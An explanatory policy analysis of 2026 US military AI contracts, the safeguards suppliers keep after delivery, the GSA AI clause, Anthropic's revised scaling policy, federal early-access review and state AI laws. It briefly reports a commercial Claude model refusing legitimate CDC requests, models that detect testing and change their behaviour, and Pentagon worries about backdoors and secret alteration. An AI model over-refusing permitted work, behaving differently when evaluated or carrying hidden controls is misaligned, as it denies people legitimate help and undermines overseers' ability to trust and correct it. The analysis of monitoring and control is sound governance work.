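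A supplier has five possible safeguards after delivery: the contract, refusals trained into the model, automatic monitoring, staff with security clearances, and the power to withdraw the service. Anthropic relied mainly on its contract terms. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deal with looser contract terms that gives the company more technical control.

### Obeying the law and going beyond it

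A contract can't physically stop a prohibited use, so it works only if the customer chooses to obey it, or if the supplier discovers a breach and has a useful remedy.

The definition of a breach depends on whether the contract repeats existing law or adds a separate prohibition. Anthropic's two bans were separate prohibitions, so they applied even to lawful uses. OpenAI's February agreement allows "all lawful purposes" and then mostly lists laws and policies that the department must follow. For example, the model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", but the department can rewrite its own policy.

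A military agency might buy phone location records from a data broker and have a model trace everyone who lives near its bases, to look for spies. If the agency's lawyers consider this lawful, a promise to obey the law would permit it, but Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans would not.

OpenAI's original wording might well have allowed this, since it ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" existing legal authorities. The 2 March amendment is much closer to Anthropic's ban. It prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans and expressly covers personal data the government has bought. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using its services.

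In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, sees two possible gaps in the amended terms' ban on domestic surveillance. The ban begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which may leave the Pentagon to decide what it means. It also covers only "intentionally" using the system for such surveillance. If a model looking for foreign agents produces files on thousands of Americans, the Pentagon could argue that it had not intended to monitor them.

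OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting a directive. If so, the contract would restrict the Pentagon beyond what the law requires. But as Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, the published wording gives this claim only limited support. It cites the weapons directive by date but doesn't say whether later versions would replace it.

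Repeating the law in a contract still has some value. OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could complain that the government had broken a promise to OpenAI. It would first have to learn of the violation.

### Refusals trained into the model

A trained refusal is part of the model, so it still operates on a network that the supplier can't monitor. It can stop a request there if the model recognises the request as forbidden.

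The weakness of relying on the model to refuse is that it has only the information its user provides. A request to match two lists of phone numbers looks much the same whether the numbers belong to foreign soldiers or Americans. An agency can also divide a forbidden project into tasks that each look harmless. Training the model to refuse more readily would catch some of these cases but also block more legitimate work, as happened when the commercial version of Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

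The Pentagon therefore has an interest in both its suppliers' contracts and how they train their models. Hegseth's January memo, which introduced the "any lawful use" requirement, also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this wording can reasonably be read to cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

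Documents that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit support this reading. In September, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had requested a special version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The phrase appears in a heavily redacted update to the prototype agreement that OpenAI signed in 2025. A separate document shows that both sides agreed to a version of this update on 6 February 2026, three weeks before OpenAI announced its deal for classified networks.

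OpenAI denied ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesman said that the document was an earlier draft, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the department had removed it before signing. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after Biddle contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

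OpenAI's explanation confirms that the Pentagon asked for the clause, but the documents don't show whether the company accepted it. Even if it did, "minimal" would still allow some refusals. OpenAI said in February that it was not giving the department models with their "guardrails off". A supplier could honestly say this about a model that refused very little, so the statement is hard to assess without knowing which military requests the model still refuses.

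### Automatic monitoring

The commercial version of Claude comes with software that looks for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a much weaker form of this software, which records a risk score for each prompt but can't block a request or change the model's behaviour. Anthropic can't see the scores, so if an officer used Claude Gov for mass surveillance and every prompt scored high, only the customer could act on it.

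By its own account, OpenAI kept more control. It provides its models only through the cloud and runs the safety software itself, including classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or answers by how risky they look. OpenAI says it can update these classifiers and "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It claimed to have better protection than other developers, who it said had weakened their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI was defending an unpopular deal at the time, but the district court's later findings about Claude Gov largely fit its description of other developers.

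Cloud-only delivery also keeps OpenAI's models off devices such as drones, and the company says this rules out fully autonomous weapons. A drone can't carry the model into places where it has no connection, but cloud-only delivery alone doesn't stop a model in a data centre from choosing targets for other software to attack. OpenAI would depend on its classifiers and its contract to prevent that.

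Nobody outside the agreement knows whether the Pentagon can have a classifier switched off. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety software, but the contract lets the Pentagon use the model for all lawful purposes. If a classifier blocks a lawful request, the two terms conflict, and the published wording doesn't show which one prevails, as Tillipman notes in Washington Technology.

Altman told staff he hoped that having the best models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. If he is right, OpenAI's technical safeguards are no more secure than Anthropic's contract terms were, because the Pentagon can press OpenAI to remove them once a rival's model is good enough.

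### Staff with clearances

OpenAI also promised that engineers with security clearances would work alongside the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". People can ask what a project is for, which classifiers can't do. An engineer helping an office connect a model to a new database may notice that the database contains Americans' records.

A security clearance doesn't entitle anyone to see every secret project. The Pentagon controls access to each one, and could leave OpenAI's staff out of a sensitive programme or end their access. An engineer who discovered a breach could not lawfully describe classified details to the public or to executives without clearances. Altman also told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", so they can give technical advice but not approve missions.

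Anthropic's top-secret clearance, which took 18 months of vetting, did not let the company see the department's prompts.

### Withdrawing the service

A supplier that finds a breach can threaten to end the contract. OpenAI says it could end its agreement if the government violated the terms. Anthropic could refuse to supply new models, but it could not recall or shut down a model already running on military systems. SpaceX was in a much stronger position when it refused to extend Starlink to Crimea, because it ran the satellites.

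Even a clear right to terminate may be hard to use during a war. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Termination also comes after the breach, so a supplier that leaves because an agency has monitored a million people cannot undo the monitoring.

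### The fear of a model that stops in mid-operation

The Pentagon, by contrast, worried that a supplier might have too much control. In the memo that justified excluding Anthropic, Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and might contain hidden biases or "backdoors", meaning secret ways to control it.

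The government gave the district court no evidence that Anthropic could turn off a model the military was using, though an officer has good reason to fear software that a distant company can turn off. Anthropic has no access to a model after providing it to the department or a defence contractor. A deployed model is static, so it does not learn from use or get worse on its own. Anthropic can't send it a small update, as with ordinary software, because changing Claude means training a new model to replace the old one. Cloud providers and the department test each new model before approving it, and Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

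The government later relied on a narrower concern, that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivery. This concern is harder to dismiss because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. But the memo did not discuss the department's own tests or explain why they would miss such a change. The court also noted that many other suppliers of defence software could try to secretly add unwanted functions.

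The evidence that Anthropic could not sabotage Claude is also evidence that it could not enforce its two bans, because a company that can't see prompts or shut down a model can't interfere with an operation, even one that the bans forbid. Michael described the bans as an attempt to gain an "operational veto", but Anthropic had given up nearly every technical means of exercising one.

OpenAI may have kept more of that power. A company that runs its own safety software in the cloud can block a request during an operation, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. Tillipman thinks the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms because they removed the risk of a shutdown and looked like an agreement instead of a constraint. The contract wording fits that description because it leaves the government to interpret the law, but the technology fits it less clearly because OpenAI may still be able to block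 requests. In Washington Technology, Tillipman notes the irony that a department opposed to company control may have accepted more of it.

### Tillipman's case against governing by contract

Tillipman calls the American approach "regulation by contract" because private agreements now contain many of the rules on military AI that a legislature might otherwise write. Such an agreement binds only the parties that signed it, and the public may never see the full text. It can also change quickly. OpenAI's surveillance terms became stricter within days because of a public backlash, without any formal legal review. The two sides could weaken them just as quickly and with less publicity.

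Her most important point is that the government decides what is lawful when it acts, while the supplier can usually object only afterwards. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that disputes an instruction must normally keep working while it pursues a claim, which may take months or years and usually ends in a payment. This process is reasonable for disputes over unpaid invoices, but it is a poor way to protect people whom an agency has wrongly monitored, since they are not parties to the contract and a payment to OpenAI would not help them.

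Suppliers also lose control when users get the model through another company. Many military users reached Claude through platforms run by firms such as Palantir, and these firms were the ones that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. The developer's rights may then depend on its agreement with the platform company as well as on any contract with the Pentagon.

The rights a supplier starts with depend on how the government buys the model. Tillipman describes five common routes:

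| Purchasing route | What happens to the supplier's limits |
|---|---|
| **Commercial purchase** | The supplier's standard terms, including its usage policy, are the starting point. The government has to negotiate for wider rights. |
| **Add-on to an existing software licence** | The terms of the existing licence usually apply, because changing them would mean reopening the whole deal. |
| **Order from the General Services Administration's schedule** | The agency inherits the terms in the central agreement and has little power to change them. |
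| **Fully negotiated contract** | The government has the most freedom to write its own terms, but the process is slow. |
| **"Other transaction" agreement** | Most federal purchasing rules do not apply, so the limits are whatever the two sides negotiate. |

The Pentagon's 2025 deals with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the usual law on contract disputes. A supplier therefore has a formal way to contest a breach only if it negotiated one.

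Contractors restrict the government all the time, according to Tillipman, which undermines the claim that a supplier has no right to do so. In a commercial purchase, a usage policy would ordinarily apply unless the government negotiated its removal. Hegseth's memo reverses that default for the Pentagon's AI contracts.

### The civilian government's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) considered terms for civilian agencies that went further than the Pentagon's standard language. In March 2026 it proposed a clause giving the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The clause would also bar the system from refusing to answer on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

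According to *GSA's New AI Clause*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, the March draft did not require suppliers to retrain their models. It targeted filters, use restrictions and system prompts (the standing instructions a supplier gives a model). The firm also saw a contradiction, since the draft required truthful answers but some refusals exist because the developer knows the model is unreliable on a subject.

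GSA then dropped the ban on refusals in its June draft, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that the agency had also pulled back from the licence for any lawful purpose.

The final clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. It mainly protects government data that a language model handles, and it does not apply to tools that a contractor uses only internally. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, another Wiley alert, a contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, vet its subcontractors and pass many of the requirements on to them. The clause also overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service. A ban on mass surveillance does not obviously conflict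 with rules on protecting data, so it might survive in a civilian contract.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government also gets new powers to test a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend its use at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or makes its answers worse. These terms help the government find out what the contractor has done to a model, but give the contractor no matching right to learn how the government has used it.

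Critics of the earlier drafts were relieved but still worried about how officials would use the clause. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). An official could apply the phrase to a model that raises ethical objections to a task, although the clause doesn't say that refusals count as ideological content.

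The clause may also make it harder for a supplier to look for breaches. It defines "government usage context", which covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how an agency works or what it is doing. Tillipman had proposed a similar test for which data the government should protect. A supplier would need these records to discover that an agency was monitoring Americans. Companies that provide services such as hosting, maintenance and security may access government data only as needed to perform the contract, and an agency could argue that enforcing the supplier's own usage policy is not part of that work.

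## Whether commitments to test and withhold models face the same pressure

AI developers have also promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft, and withhold them if they are too dangerous. A use restriction, such as either of Anthropic's two bans, gives a defence ministry a reason to object because it rules out something the ministry may want to do. Testing a model for knowledge of biological weapons does not restrict the ministry, and the results may be useful to it. The pressure on these promises therefore depends on how much each one would hinder the armed forces.

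### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed the following year (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The companies agreed to test their models for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks, share what they learned with governments and each other, and protect the weights of unreleased models. They also agreed to reward outsiders who found flaws, help people identify AI-generated content, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

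The eight commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. They outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor revoked. But none of them required a company to withhold a model that failed its tests.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed in Seoul in May 2024, went further. Sixteen developers from America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to decide in advance what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company chose its own thresholds and agreed to publish them in a frontier safety framework, a developer's policy on testing its strongest models for dangerous abilities and on what it will do if it finds them. The companies could keep sensitive details from the public but were expected to share more with trusted parties, including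 their home governments.

### How far companies kept their word to the White House

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the text. For example, the commitment on risks to society became four questions about whether a company supported its trust and safety teams, advanced safety research, protected privacy and protected children. The researchers then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on a question if they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

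The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with scores ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, and each scored at least 60%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Defence agencies have a strong interest in this commitment because a foreign army that steals the weights gets the model.

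The low score doesn't prove that the weights were badly protected. The study measured what companies disclosed, and only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting. A company that scored zero may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret, and some signatories mostly don't develop their own models, so they may have little to protect. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and included no one responsible for checking them. They recommend more precise wording and a public progress report, perhaps six months after signing.

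Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI and judged voluntary commitments by leading developers the weakest in design, although they are the main way of governing the most capable models. Rost alone rated the six, so the ranking is one researcher's judgement. Rost also points out that recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. A company can therefore keep its promise to test a model and still learn less than it thinks about how the model will behave in use.

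### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

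Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment. The company argued that the risk to society depends on every developer. It said that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive gave TIME a similar reason. Firstpost reported that the company also told Business Insider it was responding to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

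The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite gave more specific reasons in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*:

- The next level of safeguards was out of reach. Staff generally understood it to mean protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders thought a model might need this within two years. The author saw no way to achieve it in that time without something like a pause, possibly lasting years.
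- The promise distorted the company's judgement of risk. If Anthropic declared a model dangerous enough to reach the next level, it would have to stop, so staff were under enormous pressure to conclude that it wasn't. The author doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but felt the pressure.
- A pause might not have persuaded anyone else. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work on such uncertain evidence might seem to be crying wolf.

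Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Others asked why any rival should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

The post replies that the policy always allowed revisions, including if other developers did not make similar commitments, but accepts that Anthropic let people believe it had bound itself. It also argues that the old policy changed what the company did. For example, the policy led several departments to work together on making Claude harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which the author doubts they would have done otherwise.

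That argument defends having a framework better than it defends the pause. A promise to stop despite competition is useful only if it survives competition, and Anthropic withdrew this one before having to keep it. The author believes no leading developer would stop for long because of such a policy. If so, the promise gave the public less protection than it seemed to, and removing it made the policy more honest without making anyone safer.

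Anthropic's rivals had already made their promises conditional. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI said so publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework that it might adopt some measures only if other developers did too.

Version 3.0 took effect on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum to Amodei. The timing does not establish a link, and Anthropic did not cite pressure from the Pentagon as a reason for the change. The post's author had been pushing for the change for about a year, since before the contract dispute began in autumn 2025. The change also did not remove the two use restrictions, which is what the Pentagon was asking for.

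The available evidence suggests that this promise failed because of competition between developers rather than military pressure. Anthropic's worry about less careful rivals also came up in the disputes over military use, though. The physicists' first attempt to keep fission research secret also failed before any military had asked them to publish.

### What the framework covers now

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in some circumstances, but these now depend largely on its rivals. Version 3.0 of its policy describes three situations. Two of them involve a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up.

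| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, unless it loses its lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case for safety | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
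| A competitor adopts a much better precaution, which Anthropic could copy for a similar cost or less | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay in a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation the company gave as its reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but this is a statement of intent rather than a commitment.

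The policy requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in place of a general promise to pause. A report must cover all publicly released models and some that the company uses only internally, including any that do large-scale research without human involvement. Version 3.4 narrowed the internal group to models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) or from automated research. Version 3.0 also counted risks from chemical and biological weapons.

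Neither version has a rule for models built only for governments. A model that Anthropic supplies only to an intelligence agency is not public and isn't obviously "internally deployed", so Anthropic could reasonably argue that it doesn't have to report on the model. The policy does warn that the risk of a misaligned model sabotaging the work people rely on it for may eventually apply to systems "deployed within government".

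The policy has no general exemption for national security, but Anthropic may remove material from a published report to comply with national security restrictions or a contract. It must disclose any removal and aims to give a brief reason. Anthropic must commission an outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and omits important information about risk, or when the trust that helps oversee the company requests one. The reviewers would see nearly everything but could not publish confidential national security information.

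### When the government wanted more restraint

In the summer of 2026 the US government delayed the release of models that their developers were ready to sell. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" but also asks developers for early access to their strongest models. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, explains in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' abilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners. An earlier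 draft set the limit at 90 days, but the administration shortened it after technology leaders objected.

The order says it does not authorise a licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, over security concerns, and the company had to withdraw them. Conner reports that they became available again on 1 July.

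On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned a general release. The administration approved a general release on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner.

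The government kept Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days and held back OpenAI's general release for at least 12. These delays were short, but they show that a state can withhold models, which Anthropic had decided it could not promise to do alone. A developer that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors. A government can hold back all the developers in its own country, though it has much less power over foreign ones. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could hand Chinese companies a victory.

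The restraint limited public access but not the government's own use. Under the June order, officials can examine a powerful hacking model before most other people get it, and the NSA had reportedly begun to deploy Mythos. National security officials may therefore welcome a developer's decision to withhold a model from the public but not accept being denied it themselves. American officials similarly kept fission research secret while they used it to build a bomb.

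Critics from different political camps objected to how the government had acted. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, argued that a supposedly voluntary programme had become an involuntary system of preapproval. Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration on technology, called it "opaque, almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reported. Even before the export controls, the legal publication Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system through the order without statutory support.

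The administration reportedly completed its framework for early access in early August but did not publish it. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without published rules, developers cannot tell whether officials are delaying a model because it is dangerous or because they dislike its maker. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but notes that the administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. Officials could also lift such restrictions as suddenly as they impose them, so the public cannot count on the government to hold back a dangerous model that it wants released.

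### How early access could become compulsory

Tillipman argues that the government doesn't need a licensing law, because the leading developers already sell to it and want more of its business. A purchasing office could favour companies that submit their models for evaluation, and later refuse to buy from those that don't. Large contractors could then ask the same of their own suppliers, including AI developers without government contracts.

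FedRAMP, a programme for checking the security of cloud services, is a precedent. It began as guidance to federal agencies, soon became a practical requirement for selling to them, and eventually became law. A presidential memorandum issued within days of the June order directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies.

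OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the order. They may have preferred a voluntary system to a compulsory one, and they could hope to influence its terms. Both had also seen what happened after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. A company's agreement to early testing is therefore poor evidence that it would have offered the same access without pressure.

### Which promises defence agencies want kept

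Defence agencies have different interests in different parts of a safety framework. The following table is a prediction based on those interests.

| Promise | What it means for a defence agency | Likely attitude |
|---|---|---|
| **Protect model weights** | Makes it harder for foreign forces to steal the model | Support |
| **Test for weapons and hacking abilities** | Shows what enemies, and the agency itself, could do with the model | Support |
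| **Share test results with the government** | Gives early warning | Support |
| **Delay public release** | Gives time to prepare defences, if the agency keeps its own access | Support for a short delay |
| **Pause development or delay delivery to the agency** | Leaves the agency waiting while foreign rivals may continue | Resist |
| **Make the model refuse dangerous tasks** | Limits misuse by the public, but can also block military work | Support for public models, resist for its own |
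| **Publish results or allow independent review** | May reveal weaknesses to an enemy, or embarrass the agency | Resist |

The early evidence on disclosure fits this pattern. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has evaluated models under agreements with leading developers, and had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026. A week after Trump signed the June order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. Testing continued internally, according to Tillipman, so the government still had access to results that the public could no longer see.

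Tillipman accepts that the tests should stay secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. But she thinks the standard should be public, so that outsiders can judge whether officials are applying it equally to every company. She would rather have the Commerce Department's centre set the standard, with the NSA contributing classified information about threats.

Companies may fail to keep a promise even when defence agencies support it. Of the White House commitments, they scored worst on protecting model weights. Strong security costs money and slows research. The post on Anthropic's policy quotes a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of protection was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A defence ministry could provide that help, which makes security the promise most likely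 to benefit from military interest. But a company that depends on the ministry for security may find it harder to refuse the ministry's other requests.

A promise to test models is easier to keep than a promise to act on the results, because agencies are likely to care more about some results than others. A finding that a model can help terrorists make a pathogen supports what agencies already want to do. They are less likely to welcome a finding that a model is too unreliable for an operation commanders have already planned, although it might save soldiers' lives.

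### What state laws now require

Several American states have made parts of these promises mandatory. GovAI notes that companies' frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, states enacted modest proposals that resembled existing industry practice, while stricter ones failed.

California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a law in July that also takes effect in 2027. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting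 in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws mostly turn promises to disclose into legal duties. In California, a company that ignores its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but it can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change, so the law would not stop a developer from dropping a promise to pause. The main drafter of Anthropic's new policy wrote in February that no regulation had come close to requiring a pause, and that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do. If that is right, lawmakers can require a practice such as publishing a framework, but they probably won't require a pause, because no company has ever carried one out.

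The California law also does little to restrict military use. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and it lets developers redact published documents to protect national security. So although a developer must publish how it would stop a criminal from using its model to build a weapon, it does not have to address the dangers of a lawful Pentagon project.

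Congress may replace the state laws. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* reports that the three leading developers have each published a plan for federal legislation. OpenAI's plan would write the requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and stop states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It would also strengthen the Commerce Department's centre as the government's main evaluator of advanced models. Such a law would give every state the same minimum protection, but no state could later require the delays and outside checks that defence agencies have most reason to resist.
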